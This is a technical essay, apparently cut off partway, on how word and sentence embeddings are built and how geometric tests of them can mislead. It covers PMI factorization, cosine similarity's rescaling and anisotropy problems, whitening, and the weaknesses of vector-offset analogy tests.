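# Whether word and sentence embeddings encode concepts, and how tests of their geometry can mislead

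## How embeddings are made from text, and what a geometric test claims

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, a sentence or a whole document. Language software needs such a representation because spelling is a poor guide to meaning. For example, "cat" and "feline" have no letters in common. If each word has a few hundred numbers, a program can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, and compare words by comparing their points. In the 1950s, researchers chose the dimensions themselves and judged by hand where each word fell along them. Later, algorithms did both using a large collection of text, called a corpus.

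The dimensions that an algorithm produces have no labels, but people who study the resulting points keep finding arrangements they recognize. The step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen"; the months form a ring; a simple formula recovers a city's latitude and longitude from its vector. How far these findings show that the vectors encode gender, the calendar and geography depends on how the vectors were made and what each test could establish.

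### Learning from the company words keep

Nearly all the methods rest on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words appearing in similar contexts have similar meanings. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) traces it to Wittgenstein and the linguist Zellig Harris, and quotes Firth's 1957 maxim, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

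The co-occurrence of two words is how often they appear near each other in a corpus, say within sixteen words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted co-occurrences in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, about 2.7 billion words of text. They kept the 25,000 most frequent words and gave more weight to pairs that were closer together. The result is a table with one row and one column for each word, built without any dictionary, pictures or grammar.

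Such a table can reflect differences in meaning that nobody marked in the text, such as the difference between a solid and a vapour. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) found that in a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about twelve times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice". "Water", which is related to both, and "fashion", which is related to neither, had ice-to-steam ratios much closer to 1, at 1.36 and 0.96.

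GloVe (short for "global vectors") works directly from the table of co-occurrence counts. Every word gets two vectors, one for when it is the word in focus and one for when it is a neighbour. Each vector has an adjustable constant called a bias. Training changes these numbers until, for each pair of words, the dot product of one word's focus vector and the other's neighbour vector (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) plus the two biases comes close to the logarithm of the pair's count. Errors on frequent pairs count more than errors on rare ones, up to a ceiling at 100 co-occurrences, and pairs that never co-occur are left out.

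The slightly older word2vec never builds the table. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, gave it its best-known form, skip-gram with negative sampling. Here too each word has a focus vector w and a neighbour vector c, which start out as random numbers. The program slides its window along the text, and each time it meets a real pair, such as "ski" beside "winter", it nudges the numbers so that the dot product w·c rises. It then draws k words at random, typically five to twenty, pairs them with "ski", and nudges those dot products down. In symbols, for each real pair it tries to increase

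log σ(w·c) + k · E[log σ(−w·c′)],

where c′ is the vector of a randomly drawn word, E is the average over such draws, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into a probability. After a pass through billions of words users normally keep the focus vectors and throw the others away. Mikolov and colleagues were frank about what the procedure misses. It is indifferent to word order, and no combination of "Canada" and "Air" yields the airline Air Canada.

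### The matrix behind the vectors

Nothing in that objective mentions meaning, and nothing in it explains why the vectors should be any good. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out what it computes. Take one word and one neighbour, and call their dot product x. Each real occurrence of the pair pushes x up; there are #(w,c) of these. Each random draw that happens to produce the same pair pushes x down, and chance supplies about k·#(w)·#(c)/|D| of those, where |D| is the total number of pairs in the corpus. The pushes balance when e^x equals the one number divided by the other, which gives

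w·c = log( #(w,c)·|D| / (#(w)·#(c)) ) − log k.

Linguists already knew the first term on the right as pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which is the logarithm of how many times more often two words co-occur than chance predicts. If P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies, then PMI = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)). So word2vec is trained to find two sets of vectors whose dot products match a table of PMI values minus a constant, although it never computes the table. This is called factorizing a matrix.

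The solution is exact only if the vectors are long enough to give every pair its own value, and they never are. Levy and Goldberg had a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors of at most 1,000 numbers. Training therefore has to compress the table, and the result depends a good deal on which errors the compression allows. Two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, and an ordinary least-squares compression mostly fits these pairs at the expense of the others. A close match to the ideal table doesn't guarantee useful vectors either. A version of the table with the negative entries set to zero came within 0.0001% of the best possible value of the objective, but scored well below word2vec on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest".

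A later paper pinned down the compression. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the word2vec objective with a close approximation that they could solve on paper. In the solution, a relative of PMI takes its place:

M* = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)).

M* is the difference between actual and expected co-occurrence, divided by the average of the two. Suppose two words each have a frequency of 0.01, so chance predicts a joint frequency of 0.0001, but the actual joint frequency is 0.0004. The words co-occur four times as often as chance predicts, so PMI is ln 4, or about 1.39, and M* is 0.0003/0.00025 = 1.2. The two measures are nearly equal for pairs close to chance but diverge at the extremes, where M* stays between −2 and 2.

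| Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| never | −∞ | −2 |
| as chance predicts | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 times | 1.39 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 2.00 |

Like any symmetric table of numbers, M* can be written as a sum of simpler patterns. Each pattern, an eigenvector, gives every word a positive or negative score, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. A word2vec-like embedding with 200 dimensions keeps the 200 largest patterns and drops the rest. A word's coordinate along each one is its score in the eigenvector multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. (Where focus and neighbour vectors are separate, large negative eigenvalues count too, by their absolute size.) Rotating all the points together doesn't change the objective, so a single coordinate has no meaning by itself, and the useful information is in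 the distances and directions between points.

On Wikipedia, the largest pattern picked out personal names, the second government, and the third geography. Around the hundredth pattern, the words at the end of a pattern looked random ("il", "northern", "worker", "oak"). To check the theory, the 2025 paper compared scores on a standard set of analogy questions. Trained word2vec vectors got 68.0% right. Vectors computed directly from M*, without training and in about ten minutes on one modest graphics card, got 66.3%. Least-squares compression of PMI got 50.6% with the negative values set to zero and 8.4% with them left unchanged.

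The theorem covers only the approximation of word2vec, and it assumes that each word's focus and neighbour vectors are the same and that the weights on word pairs are set in a mathematically convenient way. Karkada and colleagues did not test GloVe, which fits the logarithm of the raw co-occurrence count. But if GloVe's two biases settle at the logarithms of the words' individual frequencies, its vectors also fit PMI.

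Any pattern in vectors built only from text statistics must come from those statistics. It is therefore more informative to ask which statistic produces the pattern and whether that statistic is related to the concept.

### Vectors for words in context and for sentences

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence, so "May" the month and "may" the verb share a vector. A large language model instead computes a new vector each time a word appears, and revises it from layer to layer using the surrounding words. Researchers who extract these contextual embeddings have to choose a layer, a position in the sentence and the wording of the prompt, and each choice can alter the result. For example, when Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, its vector for "May" did not fit the pattern of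 the other eleven. When the names followed the words "The month of the year is", the distortion faded over successive layers.

A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence or passage, usually produced by a model built for that purpose. EmbeddingGemma, a small model related to the Gemma language models, turns any text into 768 numbers. Those numbers jointly reflect the text's topic, wording, sentence structure and claim, so two texts can have similar vectors because they share any of these.

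It is less settled how much of the factorization account carries over to such models. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) derives a counterpart for models that learn to predict the next word. Its matrix has a row for each word and a column for each context, which is all the text before the predicted word, and records only whether the word ever follows that context in the training data. In its last step, a language model compares the vector for the context with an unembedding vector for each candidate word, and under idealized conditions these two sets of vectors factor the matrix. In a toy corpus of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the largest pattern separated plants from animals. But the conditions include having at least as many dimensions as words, and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for a vocabulary of 256,000 words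 and word-pieces. In large models, the link between text statistics and geometry therefore has to be established case by case, by predicting the geometry from the counts and checking the prediction against the model's vectors.

### Measurements and controls

Researchers mostly measure one of three things in these vectors. The simplest is closeness, usually as cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. On two standard lists of word pairs, word2vec's cosine similarities correlate at about 0.7 with human ratings of how alike or related the words are, though the measure has defects that can make unrelated items look similar.

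An offset is the difference between two vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". If many pairs with the same relation have offsets that point in nearly the same direction, it is natural to treat that direction as representing the relation, use it to complete analogies, or check where other words fall along it.

Probes test for a property directly. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum of the vector's entries, that learns to predict a property such as a word's part of speech or a city's latitude. The usual procedure, described in *Conditional probing* (2021), is to fit the probe on one set of examples and score it on another. This separation matters a great deal when the vectors are long and the examples are few. Karkada and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the vectors of 60 randomly chosen years from the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries and tested them on 60 others.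 Once a probe could use 60 coordinates, its error fell to zero on the years it was fitted to and rose sharply on the others.

A probe's good score on fresh examples does not settle what the probe has found. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a contextual embedding is computed from the sentence, so it cannot contain more information about a linguistic property than the sentence does. Under a mild assumption, it contains exactly as much. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore recover anything that a reader could work out from the text. The paper concludes that researchers should always use the best probe available, and that probing for a property is the same as learning the task from scratch. Others will take this as a reason to require more than recoverability before saying that an embedding encodes a concept.

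Controls help rule out simpler explanations for a result. A control repeats the test where the supposed concept is absent, using shuffled labels, random vectors or nonsense categories. If researchers shuffle the labels a thousand times and the real score falls in the middle of the shuffled scores, the method gives such scores even when the labels are meaningless. Other controls test a specific hypothesis. The 2026 paper proposed that seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" help arrange the month vectors in a ring. To test this, the researchers removed the months' co-occurrences with one another and rebuilt the month vectors from their co-occurrences with a few helper words. Ten seasonal words restored the correct order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not. If the number words had also restored it, the order would have been a product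 of the method.

### Four claims

A geometric result can support four different statements:

1. The pattern is present in the vectors.
2. Statistics of the text explain it.
3. It matches a concept that people have.
4. The model uses it to do something.

None of these claims implies the next, though papers, and even more so their readers, slide from one to another. Words for dates show this. In Gemma 2 2B, the vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another because the model reads a year one digit at a time and these three end in the same digits, whether or not people write about them together. Text statistics explain why the static vector for "May" lies apart from the ring of months, since the word is often a verb, but its position corresponds to no feature of the calendar. The ring itself matches the calendar very well, but that doesn't show that a model counts months by moving around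 it.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested that supposition in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base ten, gets 14, and only then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the month question into a sum produced the expected number in over 60% of trials, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The sum forms at layer 18, but no ring is reliably detectable at the position where the answer forms until layers 22 to 25. The model does end up with its answer in circular form and may use the ring for other things, but the ring does not do the addition, and examining its shape could not have shown this.

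Philosophers have made a similar distinction. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding holds that a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about that property and the system uses this information to perform its task. A probe gives evidence about the first condition. Testing the second requires intervening on the model, as Feucht and colleagues did, and checking whether its behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts.

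### Whether use in text amounts to meaning

The claim that a pattern matches a human concept involves an older disagreement about what meaning is. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) connects embeddings with linguistic structuralism, a school of thought about a century old that draws on Saussure. Structuralists hold that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words in the language, not from its sound or from an object it refers to. For example, "good" is defined by its opposition to "evil". A vector made from co-occurrence fits this view closely because it is built only from a word's relations to other words.

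How much we can conclude from the fit depends on how we read the distributional hypothesis, and Arseniev-Koehler describes two extremes. On the weak reading, a word's meaning, whatever it is, correlates with how people use the word, so co-occurrence is evidence about meaning. On the strong reading, the pattern of use is the meaning. Many positions lie in between, including the view that use is part of meaning.

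The opposing view is that meaning also needs reference, a tie between the word and the things it stands for, or experience of those things, and that text supplies neither. One argument for this view starts from the training procedure. Word2vec treats words as serial numbers. If every word in the corpus were replaced with an arbitrary code, always the same code for the same word, the geometry would be the same, and nothing in it would tie code 4,017 to snow rather than to sand. A reader who already knows what "snow" means supplies that tie. Defenders of the relational view can reply that the geometry is far from arbitrary, because the people who wrote the text could see and feel what they were writing about. Karkada and colleagues (2026) remark that language models trained on text alone arrange the names of hues in a colour wheel, and speak of "a form of perceptual grounding". The two sides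 disagree about whether these relations among colour words are grounding, or are what someone could learn by reading everything about colour without ever seeing it.

Arseniev-Koehler's example of British and American spellings illustrates how the two views differ. "Colour" and "color" refer to the same thing but appear in somewhat different contexts, so they get somewhat different vectors. A structuralist would call this a slight difference in meaning, while someone who ties meaning to reference would say it reflects where the writers are from.

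For people who think a word's meaning is its use, tracing the ring of months back to text statistics explains what the concept consists of. For people who think meaning requires reference, the same result shows how vectors can take on the right shape without reference. Most measurements need only the weaker claim that a pattern in the vectors correlates with a concept. That correlation has to be checked, and it can fail for May even if it holds for the other eleven months.

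## Cosine similarity as a measure of likeness in meaning

In symbols, the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖, the length of u, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the two lengths leaves only the angle. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) has a toy case with hand-picked vectors: "cancer therapy" at (1, 0), "tumor treatment" at (0.8, 0.6) and "weather forecast" at (0, 1). Therapy has a cosine of 0.8 with treatment and 0 with the weather. Multiplying the treatment vector by five changes neither number.

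People who read cosine similarity as likeness in meaning assume that a vector's direction carries meaning and its length does not. For some purposes, the assumption about length is wrong. In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) trained search models with cosine, which ignores length, and with scores that use it. On a set of searches that require reasoning, a model called Contriever scored 7.4 out of 100 when trained with cosine and 12.7 when trained with a score that kept the length of the document's vector. That length can reflect how relevant a document tends to be. As Feng and Watanabe had predicted, cosine did best on symmetric tasks, such as judging how alike two sentences are. The result of such a comparison shouldn't depend on which sentence comes first, but it does if the score keeps only one vector's length.

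The assumption about direction is harder to defend, because training often leaves the angles undetermined.

### Stretching the axes

Suppose a film recommender represents two films by (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a viewer by (3, 2). It predicts how much the viewer will like each film by taking the dot product of their vectors, which gives 5 and 1. The film vectors are at a right angle, so their cosine is 0. If we multiply the second coordinate of every film by 0.1 and the second coordinate of every viewer by 10, the films move to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the viewer to (3, 20). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. If we instead multiply the films' second coordinate by 10 and divide the viewers' by 10, the cosine is about −0.98. All three versions fit the viewing data equally well, so we can't use that data to determine whether the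 films are nearly identical, unrelated or nearly opposite.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, gave the general argument. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the users' vectors and the rows of B are the items' vectors. Take any diagonal matrix D, which multiplies each coordinate by its own number, with none of them zero. Since D times its inverse is the identity,

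ABᵀ = (AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ,

so replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ changes no prediction. In a dot product between a user and an item, the two rescalings cancel. Between two items they don't, because both vectors carry the same factor D⁻¹, and the dot product becomes a sum in which each coordinate has the weight 1/d². Dividing by the new lengths afterwards does not undo this, since the lengths change by different amounts for different items.

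When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between every two distinct items exactly zero, so each item is similar only to itself. Another choice makes the cosines between users equal to those computed from the raw data without a trained model.

Whether a model has this freedom depends on its penalty on large numbers, which keeps it from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues compared two common objectives, in which λ sets the strength of the penalty:

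- ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖² has the freedom, because A and B appear only as a product.
- ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²) does not, because it penalizes the users' and items' vectors separately.

With separate penalties, shrinking a coordinate for the items means enlarging it for the users, and the total penalty is lowest when the two are the same size. The solution can then vary only by rotation, which doesn't change any cosine. However, Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which the penalty on the product gave better predictions on new data than separate penalties did. In their own simulation, with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, reasonable choices of D gave very different results for which items were alike.

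### Does this happen to word vectors?

The same problem arises with word2vec and GloVe. As Levy and Goldberg's equation shows, word2vec's objective constrains only the dot products between focus vectors and neighbour vectors, but users usually compute cosines between two focus vectors. Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018), in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification*, had already pointed out that the word vectors can change shape entirely without affecting the objective, and proposed separate penalties to prevent this. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, describe the full extent of this freedom. The focus vectors can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the neighbour vectors are adjusted to compensate, so training permits shears as well as stretches. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational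 Similarity?* (2025) includes a proof that large language models have the same freedom in the vectors of their last step.

An objective that permits any stretch can still produce a good one. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, applied 1,000 random transformations to published GloVe vectors and compared the resulting cosines with human ratings of word pairs. The scores varied widely, and the original vectors scored near the top of the range. Training had therefore produced one of the better solutions, although nothing in the objective required it. The reason may be an even split between the two sets of vectors. Separate penalties enforce such a split, and the 2025 solution by Karkada and colleagues also has it, but only because they assumed that each word's two vectors are equal.

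When Carrington and colleagues chose the 300 stretching factors to suit the ratings, the correlation for word2vec rose from 0.700 to 0.797 on WordSim-353, a list of 353 rated word pairs. Much of this gain may be overfitting, as they warned, because there are nearly as many factors as word pairs. Still, the result shows that two sets of vectors can be equally good by the training objective and differ by about 0.1 in correlation on the test that people use to rank embeddings.

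### Training on unit-length vectors

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to training. Many newer models, including most sentence encoders, scale each vector to length one during training, so the dot product in the objective is already the cosine. This constraint rules out any stretch that changes the lengths. Scaling the vectors after ordinary training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed their directions.

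Bouhsine's proof has a gap. It treats a stretch that keeps a vector at length one as if it had to leave every squared coordinate unchanged, but the increases and decreases only have to cancel. For example, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have length one and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of each by √1.8 and the second by √0.2 keeps both at length one but raises their cosine to 0.8.

A third item at (1, 0) would rule this stretch out, because the stretch would change the item's length from 1 to √1.8. In general, k items with sufficiently varied coordinates rule out every stretch of k axes. Ruling out every invertible matrix except rotations takes k(k+1)/2 items, or 45,150 for vectors of 300 numbers. An encoder that accepts any sentence can produce that many items, so the reply holds in practice for such models. It does not apply to word2vec, GloVe or the internal vectors of an ordinary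 language model, because none of these are learned under this constraint.

Even a unique cosine may not measure meaning. Bouhsine counts CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, among the safe models, and the cosine between two of its image vectors is well defined. But according to *IsoCLIP* (2026), CLIP's training compares images with texts but not with other images, so nothing in it directly encourages similar images to have similar vectors. How much harm this does is open to question, and *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) re-examines the evidence.

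With text, the cosine often measures a shared topic. *semanticfa* (2026), which presents software for analysing psychological questionnaires, reports a cosine of 0.63 between "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot". A psychologist scores these items in opposite directions, but both are about how someone behaves in company, so 0.63 is reasonable as a measure of shared topic. Opposites rarely have a negative cosine, and the figure is misleading only to someone who expects them to.

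### Crowded vectors

Even a cosine of 0.63 means little until we know the typical cosine between unrelated texts. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, drew 2,000 vectors at random from each of seven models and averaged the cosines between them. The mean was 0.192 for GloVe and 0.997 for GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, with a standard deviation of 0.003 for GPT-2. A cosine of 0.99 would therefore be unusually high for GloVe but is below average for GPT-2. The comparison is rough because the GloVe vectors stood for single words and the GPT-2 vectors for sentences.

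Researchers call this crowding into a few directions anisotropy. A single large coordinate shared by all the vectors can produce it. Suppose vectors of length one have cosines ranging from −1 to 1, and each is given an extra coordinate of 10. Opposite vectors then have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, and unrelated ones have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99. The scores keep their order, but they all lie between 0.98 and 1.

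Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found coordinates like this in real models. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the average. In XLNet, a language model of GPT-2's generation whose vectors have 768 coordinates, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average cosine in two of the upper layers. In the last layer, that coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, while the squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to about 450.

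A large coordinate compresses cosine scores but preserves their order if it is the same for every word, and can determine the order if it varies. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate that contributed most to the cosines and measured how much of the variation in the original scores the rest could explain. The remaining coordinates explained 99.8% of the variation for word2vec, but only 4.6% in the next-to-last layer of Google's BERT and 2.8% in the last layer of XLNet. In these BERT and XLNet layers, one coordinate out of 768 mostly determines how word pairs rank by cosine.

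The coordinates that dominated the cosine had little to do with meaning. They responded strongly to full stops and to whether a word came first in the input. When Timkey and van Schijndel set these coordinates to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet, the models' predictions barely changed. In BERT, the mismatch between the coordinates' effect on the cosine and their effect on predictions was milder. A cosine can therefore mostly reflect something that the model hardly uses, and a low correlation with human ratings does not show that the model lacks the information. After Timkey and van Schijndel put all the coordinates on the same scale, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. Earlier researchers had taken the last layers' poor scores as a sign that word meaning fades there.

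In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) ran a larger comparison on 19 models and seven sets of labelled sentence pairs. In the ten models with well-spread vectors, cosine's correlation with the labels averaged 0.602, and no other simple measure did noticeably better. In the nine models whose vectors were crowded together, it averaged 0.324. Comparing only the rank order of the coordinates, which keeps a very large coordinate from dominating, raised that average by 0.053. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised cosine's average to 0.417 and erased 87% of the best alternative measure's advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions, as a control, erased only 10%.

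Parupudi's results also bear on Bouhsine's reply. E5-Mistral's vectors are crowded even though it was trained with a cosine objective, while multilingual BERT's are well spread without such training. Training on the cosine usually spreads vectors out, but it is safer to measure the spread than to infer it from the training method. Recent models can be crowded too. Among six recent large language models in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

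### Whitening

The simplest fix is to subtract the average vector, which removes what all the vectors share. This helped in most of the models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also vary widely. They preferred standardizing, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates.

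It starts from a large sample of vectors, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together. We can write Σ as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are uncorrelated directions and Λ lists the variance along each. The whitened version of a vector x is

z = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(x − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, rotates the axes to line up with the uncorrelated directions, divides by the standard deviation along each, and rotates the axes back. The sample then has a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. The final rotation keeps the vectors as close as possible to the originals and doesn't affect cosines. Ono and colleagues add 0.001 to each variance so that directions with almost no variance aren't stretched enormously.

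If the films in the earlier example come from a collection with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 along the two axes, whitening takes (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) back to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine falls from 0.98 to 0. The cosine after whitening would be the same however training had stretched the axes, because stretching the vectors first changes the whitened result by at most a rotation. Whitening therefore solves the rescaling problem for models that were not trained on unit-length vectors, but it does so by imposing equal weight on every direction, whether that direction carries meaning or noise.

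Ono and colleagues, who wanted to correct tests for stereotypes, compared the cosine similarities of whitened embeddings with human ratings of word pairs (WordSim-353) and sentence pairs (STS-B). SimCSE-BERT is a version of BERT whose further training spreads sentence embeddings apart.

| Model | Mean cosine of random pairs | Correlation with word ratings, before → after whitening | Correlation with sentence ratings, before → after whitening |
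|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 |

Whitening brought the mean cosine of random pairs to 0.04 or less in every model. It made GPT-2's cosines useful, when the raw ones had been almost useless, but slightly worsened word2vec's, which already worked well. The sentence scores of BERT and SimCSE-BERT also fell. Parupudi's experiment suggests a reason for these losses. Removing the leading directions from models with well-spread vectors made cosine slightly worse, so in those models the directions with the most variance carry some of the meaning. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*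 (2024) describes a similar result for Meta's LLaMA 2. Whitening spread its vectors almost perfectly evenly but did not make them better for classifying texts.

Carrington and colleagues had tried much the same thing in 2019. To make the solution unique, they required the word vectors to have equal spread in every direction and no correlation between directions, which is whitening without subtracting the mean. This made the cosines unique for both GloVe and word2vec. On WordSim-353, their correlation with human ratings rose from 0.601 to 0.641 for GloVe but fell from 0.700 to 0.645 for word2vec.

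The stretch that Steck and colleagues used to make all the items unrelated was also a whitening of this kind. When there are as many dimensions as items, such whitening puts every pair of vectors at a right angle, even if their values are random, so it can create regular shapes that have nothing to do with meaning.

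## Analogies by vector arithmetic

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported the most famous result about word vectors in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and got a point very close to "queen". They proposed that every relation between words has its own offset, so that the offset from "apple" to "apples", for example, is nearly the same as the one from "car" to "cars".

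Their vectors came from a recurrent neural network, an early kind of language model, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. To test the idea on more than a few examples, they wrote 8,000 grammatical questions such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" The best vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing.

The general question is "A is to B as C is to what?", and the method adds the offset B − A to C. In the royal example, A is "man", B is "woman" and C is "king". The sum hardly ever coincides with a word's vector, so the answer D is the word x whose vector has the highest cosine with the sum:

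D = argmax cos(x, C + B − A), taken over all words x in the vocabulary.

A second 2013 paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues), introduced a larger set of 19,544 questions, which became the standard test. Word2vec scored 68.0% on it in the comparison with M* described earlier. The paper also added, in parentheses, the condition that the search discards the words in the question, so x can be any word except A, B and C. Most of the method's success depends on this condition, though it seems harmless because a person wouldn't offer "king" as the answer either.

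### What the standard test rewards

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the search with and without the exclusion, using word2vec vectors trained on British web pages and the 2013 English Wikipedia. Of the 14 categories of standard questions, five concern facts about the world (common capitals, all capitals, US cities and their states, currencies and nationalities), one concerns gender, and eight concern grammar, such as plurals, comparatives and adverbs. Without the exclusion, the word closest to the sum was C, the starting word ("king" in "king − man + woman"), in 93% of cases, and B ("woman") in another 5%.

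Excluding C leaves its neighbours as the main candidates, and the right answer is often the nearest of them. "Screaming" is close to "scream" whether or not other verbs have a similar offset. To find out how much of the score came from this closeness, Linzen tried search rules that use less of the question. The simplest returns the nearest neighbour of C, without using A or B. Another returns the word closest to B and C together, without using A. All the rules exclude A, B and C as answers. The table gives the share of questions each rule got right, for vectors trained with three sizes of context window.

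| Words counted on each side | Full offset rule | Ignoring A | Nearest neighbour of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The vectors from the narrowest window scored lowest on accuracy, the usual measure for ranking embeddings. But they beat both baselines by the largest margin, and so gave the most evidence of consistent offsets.

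Results differed widely between categories. With the five-word window, the nearest neighbour of C was the right answer to 70% of the plural questions. When Linzen subtracted the offset instead of adding it, computing C − (B − A), 45% of the plural answers were still right. The plural questions therefore mostly measure whether a noun is close to its own plural. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so a correct answer there is better evidence of a regular offset.

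Linzen's other control was to reverse each question. If the step from Chicago to Illinois matches the step from Sacramento to California, the reverse steps match too, so accuracy should be the same in both directions. On US cities, accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.17 when the questions were reversed. Part of the reason is that a state has many cities but the test accepts only one of them. That doesn't explain the drop from 0.90 to 0.53 on common capitals, since each country has only one capital. Across the categories, the change in the offset rule's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change in accuracy of the nearest-neighbour rule, which doesn't use the offset.

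Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, measured the same imbalance in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Identifying one word in a set of 400,000 GloVe vectors takes 18.6 bits. On the standard questions, knowing that the answer is near C provides about 15.3 of them, and knowing the offset provides about 1.8. The figures by category agree with Linzen's. The offset provides 0.5 bits for plurals, 5.1 for superlatives, and 1.2 for family words such as king and queen.

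Montalvão concludes that closeness matters far more than the analogy. Closeness does provide far more information in total, but it leaves only about 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and the offset removes more than half of that. On a harder set of questions, the offset added about one bit of uncertainty for relations such as synonyms and antonyms.

### Measuring the offsets directly

A bad test of regular offsets doesn't show that the offsets are irregular. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the two questions, starting with the algebra of the score. Write p for the offset B − A and q for the offset D − C. The dot product of the sum with the right answer is

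(C + p)·D = C·D + p·q + p·C.

The first term measures how close C and D are. Only the second compares the two offsets, and the third is the same for every candidate answer. In Google's word2vec vectors, trained on news articles, the closeness term was the largest and the offset term was almost always smaller.

The algebra also shows why C is the nearest word to the sum when the search doesn't exclude it. The sum and the right answer each lie one offset away from C. If the two offsets are equally long, the right answer is nearer to the sum than C is only when the angle between the offsets is less than 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). Fournier and colleagues found that the average cosine between offsets of the same relation was only about 0.3 even for grammatical endings.

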